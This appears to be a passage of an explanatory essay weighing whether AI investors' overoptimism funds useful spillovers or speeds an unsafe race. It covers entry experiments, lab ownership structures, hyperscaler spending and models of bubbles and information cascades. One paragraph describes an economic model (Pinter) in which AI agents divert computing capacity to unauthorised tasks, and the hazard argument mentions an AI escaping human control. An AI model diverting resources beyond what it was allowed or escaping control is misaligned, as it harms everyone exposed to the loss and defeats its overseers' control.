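# Overoptimism among AI investors: social benefit or safety hazard?

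## What does it mean for AI investors to be too optimistic, and who bears the results?

AI investors are too optimistic when they expect a higher return, or a lower chance of failure, than the available evidence supports. These investors include venture funds, buyers of listed shares, lenders, and the technology companies that own the largest data centres. Much of their money goes to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and to the chips, buildings and power those labs use.

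AI investors who are too optimistic will lose money on average. Normally that would concern only them, but AI investment also affects people who haven't invested. On one view, these people benefit because the excess investment funds inventions and infrastructure that others later use. On the opposing view, it funds a race in which arriving first is worth so much that developers are tempted to give up safety for speed.

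### Kinds of error

Investors are overoptimistic when they rate the chance of success higher than the evidence at the time supports, so a loss alone does not prove overoptimism. Suppose a fund backs ten unrelated start-ups, and each has a one-in-ten chance of paying back twenty times the stake. The fund would double its money on average, but it would still have about a one-in-three chance of losing everything.

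Overoptimism of this sort concerns outcomes, so investors can expect too much of a whole industry while holding a modest view of their own talents. Overconfidence, which means rating one's own skill or knowledge too highly, is only one cause of it. *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a 2008 psychology paper by Moore and Healy, found that researchers had used even this narrower word for three separate things. People overestimate their own performance, like a student who thinks he got five answers right when he got three. They overplace themselves, wrongly ranking themselves above others. And they are too certain, drawing too narrow a range around their best guess. For instance, finance chiefs of large American companies gave ranges for the yearly return on the S&P 500 share index that they thought were 80% likely to contain the true figure. The ranges contained it 33% of the time, according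 to research cited in *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022).

People can overestimate their own performance while underplacing themselves relative to others, or do the reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses move towards what they expected beforehand, especially when they are guessing about others. Suppose everyone expected to score five on a quiz and everyone scored two. A typical participant might guess that she scored three and the others scored four. She has overestimated her score but still thinks she did worse than the others.

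For investment, the ranking error seems to matter most. In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then let each choose which of the two to compete on for a cash-like prize. The odds of winning depended on rank among those who chose the same quiz. Two-thirds picked the easy quiz, and the crowding cut their expected winnings to $2.52 on average, against $5.09 for those who picked the hard one. Participants underestimated their own scores on the easy quiz, guessing 5.86 on average and scoring 6.96, but they overestimated how they ranked against others. This was a small version of excess entry, in which more firms enter a market than can expect to earn back their costs.

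Training a frontier model is extremely hard, which on this evidence should deter people from trying. Cain and colleagues argue that those who still enter a difficult contest are the minority who believe, sometimes correctly, that they are better than their competitors. The experiment is limited evidence about professional investors, because doubling the prize barely changed what participants chose, and investors presumably pay more attention to the size of the prize.

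Optimists and pessimists can both be too certain, and excessive certainty makes people bet more heavily on whatever they already believe.

### What investors can be wrong about

AI investors have to judge what the technology will do, which companies will profit from it, and how dangerous it is. They can be wrong about any one of these and right about the others.

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that many people who bought internet shares at their peak lost money even though the internet transformed the economy. It argues that the same could happen in AI if the long-run value goes to firms other than those now receiving the capital. In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, the economist Brad DeLong optimistically guesses that users will gain quickly from cheap access to data in ordinary language, while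 profit margins will move from the owners of models to firms with trusted data and reliable service. Rivalry between labs produces a similar mistake. If only one of four labs can win the market, and each lab's backers put its chance at 40%, the chances add up to 160%, so some backers must be too optimistic, however well they understand AI.

Investors may have worse information about AI's dangers than about any other part of the investment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) comments on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He judges that the company mentioned existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its future) only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". This is one critic's reading, but an investor could plausibly study revenue closely and hardly think about the danger.

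### How money reaches a frontier lab

Investors usually have little say in how an AI lab behaves. Venture funds and other private investors decide whether to buy new shares and at what price, but their votes count for less than in an ordinary company. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes as of October 2025 as 26% for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for employees and other investors. Yet the foundation alone appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. It can also veto new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

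Public shareholders are in much the same position. In November 2026 Anthropic closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each of those shares carries one vote, but the founders' company holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust run by people with no financial stake elects most of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders who think the lab is careless can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders.

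Hyperscalers, the companies that own very large cloud data centres, both finance AI labs and do business with them. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI came with access to the lab's technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. One of these, Broadcom, supplies equipment, offers to finance the rent on it, and now owns about $1 billion of the stock. Supply contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay. This gives suppliers leverage that their shares do not, though Zinner notes that it does not prove anyone has used that leverage to pressure the company. A supplier that profits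 from the lab's purchases can sensibly pay more for shares than an outsider would, so a high price from such a buyer is weak evidence of overoptimism.

Lenders often invest in AI less directly, by financing data centres. Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. They also use separate companies to keep most of the debt off their own accounts. Such a company borrows money, builds a data centre and leases it to the hyperscaler, then repays the lenders from the rent. The company that finances Meta's Hyperion centre in Louisiana raised $27 billion in loans from private credit funds and $3 billion of equity, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. Lenders collect interest but get no share of the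 profits if the investment does well. They care whether the rent is paid, and they negotiate collateral and guarantees, while the hyperscaler's managers decide what to build.

When expectations fail, shareholders lose first, followed by the private credit funds and insurers exposed to the debt, and any hyperscaler that guaranteed it. People who never bought a share can also suffer if the economy slows. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that the end of earlier investment booms in property, mining, oil and technology coincided with a slowdown in economic growth of more than one percentage point on average.

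### Private and social return

The private return on an investment is what it pays its investors. The social return is what it yields to everyone, including gains and harms that don't reach the investors. Economists call a gain or harm to people outside the transaction an externality. Spillovers are the beneficial externalities of innovation, such as knowledge or infrastructure that others can use.

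A hypothetical project costs 100, and its true expected return to investors is 70. Spillovers to other people are worth 60, and the expected harm to outsiders is *h*. A calibrated investor, whose expectations match the evidence, expects to lose 30 and declines. An overoptimistic investor expects the project to return 120, for a profit of 20, and invests.

| | Investors | Outsiders | Society as a whole |
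|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated investor declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overoptimistic investor enters | 70 − 100 = −30 | 60 − *h* | 30 − *h* |

The error helps society if *h* is below 30 and hurts it if *h* is above 30. Between 30 and 60, outsiders still gain, but by less than the investors lose. Because *h* is an average over possible outcomes, a rare disaster can account for most of it. A 1% chance of a loss of 3,000 is enough to bring *h* to 30.

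In general, the error benefits society when spillovers minus harm exceed the investors' loss. Two investors can overrate their projects by the same 50, for the same reason, and one can benefit society while the other harms it. Judging whether overoptimism is good for society therefore requires knowing the externalities, not just the investors' psychology.

It helps to know what the investors got wrong. If the technology worked but customers or rival firms captured the value, the spillovers may include the 50 that the investors expected and never received. If the technology itself disappointed, the spillovers probably shrank along with the profit, and the figure of 60 is too high.

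The cost of 100 may also understate the cost to society. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) distinguishes the private cost of a data centre from its social opportunity cost, the value of what the same resources could have produced elsewhere. If those resources would have produced 120 for society in another use, the net gain in the example falls from 30 − *h* to 10 − *h*.

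A bubble is a period when asset prices are well above what the assets' future earnings justify, for example if shares in many such projects traded near 120 when their earnings supported 70. The technology can still be valuable. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, after which large companies failed while demand for digital communication kept growing.

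Investors can also invest too much when their beliefs are correct. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, the agents divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, and more total diversion raises the probability of a loss that hits everyone. Suppose that probability is 10% and the loss would destroy half of all income. An owner then expects to keep 95% of income and invests accordingly. Each owner is too small to change the 10% alone, so owners ignore their own effect on it, but their combined investment raises it. Under Pinter's conditions for a one-sector economy, the market overinvests, and a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would leave people better off.

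The result can reverse when there are two sectors. In Pinter's numerical example, adding AI capacity to a sector that makes devices leaves software relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, useful work becomes more rewarding for the software agents, and total diversion falls. The market in this example had invested too little. So even well-informed investors may invest too much or too little from society's point of view, and overoptimism adds to an amount that was already too high or too low.

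### Two opposing theses

According to the benefit thesis, it would be a mistake to correct investors' overoptimism. Nobody can know the returns on a truly new technology in advance, so investors who insist on evidence will wait, and if everyone waits, nobody produces the evidence. *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) formalizes this argument. When most people follow the herd, others learn little from their actions. An overconfident entrepreneur ignores the herd, acts on private information and so reveals it. Such entrepreneurs fail more often, but a group does better with some of them than with none. The economist William Janeway, whom DeLong quotes, also describes "productive bubbles" in which the companies that built the infrastructure went bust and "no one tore up the railroad tracks". Since inventors capture only part of the value they create,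 investors who judge returns accurately will turn down many projects that society needs, and overoptimistic investors fund some of them. On this view, the losses fall mainly on people who chose to take a risk, and the gains go to anyone who later uses the technology.

Supporters of the hazard thesis can accept all of those spillovers. They argue that overoptimistic money also keeps more labs in the race, buys them more computing power sooner, and leaves less time to make each new system safe. A lab that slows down loses ground to rivals whose backers are just as hopeful. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing that the company will not slow frontier development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, but an AI system that escapes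 human control could harm everyone without any such limit, and nobody could write off the loss and start again as investors did after the railways. On this view, investors' overoptimism mainly speeds up AI development. Most of the benefits would still arrive some years later with a slower build-up, whereas a catastrophe would forfeit them for good.

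## Are AI investors too optimistic?

Both theses assume that AI investors are too optimistic, which is plausible but hard to show. Companies are spending far more on data centres than those centres have so far brought in. But AI revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, and companies can overspend even when nobody has misjudged the odds.

### What investors are paying

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply) in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates this total from the companies' own guidance. In January, their guidance added up to about $640 billion. Some of the money has little to do with AI, since Amazon's figure also includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing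 3Q results*).

The table sets this spending beside each company's revenue and its free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital expenditure.

| | Planned 2026 capital expenditure | Spent in third quarter | Free cash flow | Third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | $78.7bn | −$42.4bn (12 months) | Cloud: $46.0bn, up 39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn (quarter) | Cloud: $30.7bn, up 103% |
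| Microsoft | $170bn | $45.2bn | $18.6bn (quarter) | Azure cloud: $33.2bn, up 48% |
| Meta | $135–145bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn (quarter) | Whole company: $64.6bn, up 26% |

The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count. Their existing businesses aren't failing. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in 29% more cash than a year earlier, but its purchases of property and equipment grew by much more. The strain on profits is clearest at Meta, where revenue rose 26% but the operating margin halved from 40% to 20% (Meta, 2026). *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confidence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Microsoft still generates spare cash, though 27% less than a year ago.

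Companies are covering the gap by borrowing and selling shares. In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares and stopped buying back its stock, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Across the industry, debt issued for the build-up had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the 2023 total. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) adds that the Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of further leases and guarantees that do not appear as debt on company balance sheets. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure, including debt and such commitments, at just over $4 trillion, according to *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

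Much future spending is already under contract. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and run past 2031. That is slightly more than the company's total assets. The frontier labs are much smaller but have also made large commitments. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. Those figures are a year old, and OpenAI has since signed a further agreement with Amazon. Among suppliers, Microsoft has yet to deliver $677 billion of products and services that commercial customers have contracted for, 73% more than a year earlier, according to *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (Xinhua, 2026).

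The three cloud businesses in the table took in about $110 billion in the third quarter, while the four companies spent $210 billion on capital expenditure. This comparison is rough because cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and computing, Meta has no comparable cloud business, and a data centre bought this quarter will earn money for years. The cloud businesses are also profitable. Google Cloud's operating income tripled in a year to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

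### Anthropic's share offering

Public investors had their first chance to price a frontier lab in November 2026, when Anthropic went public at $83 a share. That price was above its expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale initially raised $81.3 billion. That beat the record SpaceX set in June, when it raised $75 billion initially and $85.7 billion after its underwriters exercised an option to buy extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

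Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The closing price implies a value of about $1.75 trillion, based on the share count behind the $1.5 trillion figure.

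Investors were clearly eager, but first-day gains are common in share offerings because companies and their banks often set the price low enough to be sure of selling all the shares. The swing during the day may be more informative. The market's valuation of Anthropic changed by about $260 billion between the opening and the close, which suggests that buyers had only a rough idea of what the company was worth.

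### Why a high price is not proof

An analyst who calls $1.5 trillion too high needs an estimate of what Anthropic's shares should be worth. In the simplest model, the shares are worth *D* / (*r* − *g*), where *D* is next year's payout to shareholders, *r* is the yearly return investors require, and *g* is the yearly rate at which the payout grows forever.

If investors require a 10% annual return and expect payouts to grow 4% a year, Anthropic would have to pay out $90 billion next year to justify a value of $1.5 trillion. If they require 8% and expect 5% growth, it would have to pay out only $45 billion. Anthropic is more likely to reinvest its money for some time. If it paid nothing for five years, its first payout would have to be about $145 billion under the first set of assumptions and $66 billion under the second. An analyst who expected a first payout of $100 billion would find the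 shares overpriced under the first set and cheap under the second, and neither set is unreasonable.

Economists call this the joint-test problem: any test of whether a price is right is also a test of the model of earnings and required returns behind it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* tries to reduce the problem by combining five kinds of evidence:

1. Sort companies by how much they depend on AI and by what they supply, such as chips, cloud computing, models or applications.
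2. Estimate what each asset's future cash flows justify, and measure how far the price exceeds that estimate.
3. Test whether prices have grown explosively.
4. Measure hype in news and investor sentiment, and count how many new shares companies are selling.
5. Check whether capital expenditure is likely to pay for itself, given how long the equipment lasts and how heavily customers use it.

The explosiveness tests in the third step compare each period's price with the one before to detect whether gains are building on earlier gains, so that the price grows at an accelerating rate. Ordinarily, a price wanders, and past gains are little help in predicting future ones. The researcher repeats the test over many stretches of time to find when an explosive episode began and ended. Even a clear positive result would not prove that investors were wrong, because a company's share price should grow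 explosively if its earnings do.

The study sets out a plan for running these tests and concludes from published evidence that, as of May 2026, AI was "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". It found bubble-like features among highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. Anthropic, then still private, was in the first group. But the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure had high margins and revenue they had already earned. The study's conclusion is an informed judgement about where to look for overoptimism.

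### The case for excess

Some AI revenue comes from circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. If a chipmaker puts $10 billion into a lab and the lab buys $10 billion of chips, the chipmaker can report $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Investors who take those sales as proof of demand may bid up both companies' valuations, which makes the next round of financing easier.

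Financial links between technology companies are large enough to affect their reported revenue and profits. OpenAI, which Microsoft partly owns, accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's $92.3 billion revenue in the third quarter, according to the German technology site dasTECHNO (*Microsoft Quartalszahlen*, 2026). If all of that was for cloud computing, it was nearly a third of Azure's revenue. Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain on its investments in Anthropic. Alphabet went from a $10.7 billion gain on its shareholdings to an $8.7 billion loss a year later, which explains most of the fall in its net income.

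Circular financing exaggerates demand only to the extent that the customer has no other money. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, so their users can fund much of their spending. Anthropic's offering has also raised tens of billions of dollars from public investors, which makes it less dependent on its suppliers' money, though public investors can be overoptimistic too.

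A second worry is that AI chips lose value quickly. A railway could carry trains for decades after its builder went bankrupt, but a chip may be obsolete within a few years. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. If the same share applies to a full year's spending of $200 billion, the equipment costs $130 billion, or about $22 billion a year over six years. If it lasted only three years, it would cost about $43 billion a year.

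Alphabet could absorb the difference, since its operating income was $40.6 billion in the third quarter. A data-centre company that had borrowed against the same chips might not survive. Today's profits also reflect little of the current spending, because companies spread the cost over the equipment's expected life. Alphabet charged $8.4 billion of depreciation in a quarter when it spent $51.4 billion. While customers want more computing than anyone can supply, they should use even old chips, so the six-year assumption won't be properly tested until supply catches up.

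In December 2025 the economist Servaas Storm argued that scaling, the strategy of improving AI by training larger models with more computing power and data, must fail. If he is right, companies are building data centres for improvements that will never arrive, and the investment will not pay off whatever accounting assumptions they use.

Events since then have gone against the technical part of this argument. Todd predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Someone who shares Storm's view could argue that much of this gain came from better training methods and not from scale alone. But those methods also use a great deal of computing power, so this does little to show that the data centres will stand idle. The financial part of the argument remains unresolved, because models can keep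 improving while competition passes most of the benefit to customers. Three of the four largest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

### Forecasts that were too low

Comparing past forecasts with what happened is a way to test for overoptimism without a model of share prices. If people expect too much of AI, outcomes should fall short of their forecasts more often than they exceed them.

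In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that they mostly underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were the only group to overestimate it, though slightly. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that level about half a year early.

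This is good evidence that enthusiasm for AI had some basis, but weaker evidence about whether investors are too optimistic. Todd scored forecasts of capabilities and revenue, and neither guarantees a profit. A shareholder who correctly predicted Anthropic's revenue could still overpay for its shares. The exception also matters because company leaders decide how much to spend on data centres, and their forecasts probably influence investors more than a superforecaster's do.

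Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS, the company's cloud business, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue in five to ten years. AWS's revenue is now running at $184 billion a year, so it would have to grow by about 40% a year to reach $1 trillion in five years, or about 18% a year to do so in ten. It grew 39% in the latest quarter, so roughly maintaining that pace would be enough to get there in five years, but few businesses of that size have kept up such growth for long.

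Some commentators have changed their minds as results came in. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called AI a bubble in November 2025 and withdrew the claim in March 2026. One analyst's reversal is weak evidence about the right price for AI shares, but it is a reason not to treat the bubble as an established fact.

### Overinvestment without error

Investors can lose heavily on a new technology even if they use all the available evidence correctly. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi give one reason in their work on the Nasdaq boom of the late 1990s and another in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009).

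The first reason is that uncertainty about growth makes a share more valuable. In the formula above, with a payout of $1 next year and a required return of 10%, a share is worth $20 if investors know that growth will be 5%. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share would be worth $12.50 in the first case and $50 in the second, for an average of $31.25. Expected growth is the same, but the fair price is more than 50% higher because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away. If growth then turns out to be 2%, the price falls by 60%, which looks like a burst bubble even though investors made no mistake.

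The second reason is that a technology's risk changes as it spreads. At first only a few companies use it, and investors can limit their risk by owning many other investments. If early results are good, the whole economy may adopt it. A disappointment would then hurt almost every company, so owning other shares offers less protection and investors demand a higher return. Suppose they expect a $1 annual payout to grow 4% a year, and the return they require rises from 7% to 10%. The share price falls from $33 to $17, even though expected earnings haven't changed. Pástor and Veronesi found support for this pattern in the spread of American railways between 1830 and 1861 and of the internet between 1992 and 2005. In their model, the rise and fall in share prices are obvious in hindsight, but investors cannot predict them because they don't know whether the technology will succeed widely.

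Buyers may also pay more for a share than its earnings justify because they expect to resell it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* explains that this can be rational if the excess part of the price grows fast enough to compensate for the risk of a crash. If investors require a 10% annual return and there is a 20% chance each year that the excess disappears, it must grow by 37.5% each year it survives. Such buyers can push the price too high even if they judge the company's prospects accurately.

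Falling behind may cost managers more than building too much, which gives them another reason to overspend. They have to order data centres before they know how much demand there will be. Suppose unneeded capacity would waste $100 billion, while lacking capacity in a boom would cost $500 billion. Building is then worthwhile if the chance of a boom is above one in six. A manager who correctly puts the chance at 20% should build, despite an 80% chance of wasting the $100 billion.

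Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies split a $300 billion market equally. If only one spends $100 billion on new capacity, it captures $280 billion of the market and keeps $180 billion after costs, while its rival gets $20 billion. If both spend, they still split the market equally but keep only $50 billion each. Each company does better by spending, whatever the other does, but together they are $200 billion worse off than if neither had spent. Better forecasts would not help, because both companies already understand the situation.

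Alphabet seems to face a choice of this kind. Growth in its search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and investors fear that people will use AI instead of search. Its shares fell almost 13% the day after it announced those results, wiping out $500 billion of market value, as Chittum reports. That is more than two years of capital expenditure at its current rate. If AI does threaten search, spending too much on AI may cost Alphabet less than spending too little.

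These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Earnings | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Overoptimism | Fall short of forecasts more often than they beat them | Give poor returns on average |
| Uncertainty about a new technology | Miss forecasts about equally in both directions | Can fall sharply even if the technology succeeds |
| Buying to resell | May match forecasts | Rise at an unusual pace until buyers lose interest |
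| Fear of falling behind | Are low across the industry, as managers expected | Fall when a company announces surprisingly high spending |

The hyperscalers' October results fit the last explanation fairly well. Amazon's shares dropped about 7% after it reported deeply negative cash flow and repeated its spending plan. Microsoft's rose about 4% after it spent less than analysts had predicted. Shareholders carried away by AI would probably have welcomed the spending. Three companies in one week are a small sample, though, and Alphabet and Amazon also missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and earnings, while Microsoft beat them.

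Overoptimism is easier to suspect among investors in the labs themselves, because the labs' valuations depend on profits many years away. But uncertainty about those profits could justify a high price for Anthropic even if its investors are not overoptimistic. A fall in its share price would not show which explanation is right, since it could happen under either. Stronger evidence of overoptimism would be profits at Anthropic and similar companies that fall short of investors' expectations year after year.

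## How can entrepreneurs who misjudge their odds benefit everyone else?

Most of the research behind the benefit thesis concerns people who start businesses rather than people who finance them. Founders are easier to study than AI investors because many start firms every year and researchers can count how many fail. The thesis holds only if founders misjudge their odds and their mistakes leave other people better off.

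### Do founders misjudge their odds?

The best-known test is an experiment in Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, participants decided whether to enter a market that had room for a fixed number of successful firms, and everyone knew that number. *Rational Entrepreneurs or Optimistic Martyrs?* (Dosi and Lovallo, 1995) describes the payoffs. Successful entrants shared about $50, with the most going to the highest-ranked, and every other entrant lost $10. If the market had room for two, the winner received $33 and the runner-up $17. Five entrants beyond the market's capacity were enough to wipe out the group's profit.

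In some rounds, a random number decided each person's rank. In others, rank depended on a quiz that participants took after choosing whether to enter. Entrants as a group earned $16.87 on average in the random rounds but lost $1.56 in the quiz rounds. Given the payoffs, this means almost two more people entered per round when rank depended on skill. The same people played both kinds of rounds, so a general liking for risk cannot explain the difference.

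Participants forecast the number of entrants accurately on average, so many must have expected the group to lose money and themselves to be an exception. Excess entry was much worse when the experimenters had asked for volunteers who thought they knew more than most people about sports or current events. Dosi and Lovallo attribute this to reference group neglect, the tendency to forget that competitors have selected themselves too. A cook may be right to think he is among the best 5% of the population, but most people who open restaurants are in that 5% too. Backers of an AI lab would make the same mistake if they admired its researchers without asking how good the other labs' researchers are.

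Real founders are at least as confident as the participants in these experiments. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 people who had recently started or acquired a small business. Of these, 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, but only 39% gave those odds to "any business like yours". 33% thought their own success was certain. Their confidence had almost nothing to do with preparation, as differences in education, experience and starting capital explained about 1% of the variation in how they rated their own chances.

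These founders were probably too optimistic, but it is hard to say by how much. Cooper and colleagues cite studies in which 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years, and a founder who sells a business may have done very well. In a later study by the economist Brian Headd, about half of new firms closed within four years, but roughly a third of the owners who closed considered the business a success, which leaves a failure rate of about 33%. The average founder in the survey put the chance of failure at 19%, so the gap between expected and actual failure may be much smaller than it would be if every closure or sale counted as a failure.

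Returns are a better measure than survival. In *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), Thomas Åstebro studied 1,091 inventions by independent inventors. Fewer than one in ten reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, while six returned more than 1,400%. Someone who had financed all 1,091 would have earned 11.4% a year before tax, more than a safe bond but less than early-stage venture funds had earned over the long run.

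Inventors might accept such odds without misjudging them, if they love the work enough to accept low earnings. In *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, Åstebro, Herz and colleagues (2014) consider whether people start businesses because they like risk, are overconfident, or enjoy being their own boss. They conclude that no single explanation fits all the evidence. They describe a clearer sign of misjudgement in a study of 820 Canadian inventors who paid a centre to evaluate their ideas. After the centre advised them to stop, almost a third kept spending money and half kept spending time, and their further efforts produced little or no value.

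### Failure without overconfidence

Many founders would fail even if nobody were overconfident. Hogarth and Karelaia show this in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* with a model in which potential founders have only a rough idea of their own skill. Suppose only the top 31% by skill can succeed. Each person's estimate of her skill is right on average, but its correlation with her true skill is only 0.5. She allows for this imprecision and enters only if she expects to make a profit. In the simulations, 11% of potential founders enter, and 35% of those fail.

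The entrepreneurs who fail are those who happened to overestimate their skill. Others wrongly thought they weren't good enough and stayed out of the market, so nobody sees their mistake. Even if the population underestimates its skill by 0.9 standard deviations on average, fewer than 2% of people enter, and 20% of those entrants fail. A researcher who interviewed the failures would find that all of them had overestimated their skill, even though the population as a whole was far too modest.

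Hogarth and Karelaia also use this argument against Camerer and Lovallo's conclusion. A rough idea of one's own ability is more useful than none, so in a market with few places, it can make sense for more people to enter when rank depends on skill than when rank is random.

That reply can explain why entrants fail, but not why they lose money on average. People who judge their odds without bias, and who enter only when they expect at least to break even, should break even or better as a group. In the experiments that Dosi and Lovallo summarize, entrants under the skill rule lost money on average every time. Imprecise judgement alone therefore doesn't seem to explain those results. It probably does explain a good part of real business failure, so although founders are overoptimistic, they are less so than failure rates suggest.

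### Acting on private information

In Bernardo and Welch's model, how much a group gains from entrepreneurs who defy the herd depends on how badly copying goes wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) use a simple model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* to work out how badly it does.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a new technology that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint, perhaps from a test or a conversation with a customer, that is right 60% of the time. Each can see what earlier people chose but not their hints.

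1. The first person follows her hint, so everyone can infer what it was.
2. The second person makes the same choice if his hint agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third person should copy them whatever her own hint. The first choice revealed one hint in its favour, and the second probably reflected another.
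4. The third person's choice now reveals nothing about her hint. The fourth person knows no more than she did and copies too, as does everyone after him.

Economists call it an information cascade when people sensibly ignore their own information and the group stops learning. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out as evidence, and the third person starts the process again.

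Suppose the technology is good. The first person adopts it with probability 0.6. The second then adopts it with probability 0.8, the 60% chance of a good hint plus half of the 40% chance of a bad one. Both adopt it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and both reject it with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If they make different choices, the process restarts. The herd makes the right choice with probability 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.28), or 63%, and the wrong one 37% of the time. For hints of any accuracy *p*, the chance of a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

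Someone who ignored the crowd would be right 60% of the time, and watching others raises that to only 63%. Yet a large group would find the right answer almost every time if its members could see all of one another's hints.

Now suppose the second person is overconfident and always follows his own hint instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him can then infer his hint. The herd's chance of error falls from 37% to 34%, and every later person benefits. He loses nothing, because the hints had cancelled out and either choice was equally good.

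Breaking up a herd requires a greater sacrifice, which is central to Bernardo and Welch's model. After two people have adopted the technology, a third whose own hint is unfavourable would be right 53% of the time if she copied them and 47% if she rejected it. An overconfident person rejects it anyway. She is more likely to be wrong, but she gives later people a reason to use their own hints again.

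### How many overconfident people does a group need?

A group with no overconfident people learns almost nothing after the first few choices, while a group made up entirely of overconfident people produces plenty of information that nobody uses. Bernardo and Welch find that society does best when the share of overconfident people is such that the value of the extra information balances the harm from the extra failures. That share depends on how large the group is, how overconfident those people are and how accurate people's private information is.

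To illustrate the numbers with a simpler arrangement than theirs, suppose some members of a group of 100 go first and follow their own hints, which are again right 60% of the time, and the rest copy the majority.

| Group size | People who follow their own hints | Share of the group making the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 68% |
| 100 | 31 (the best number) | 79% |
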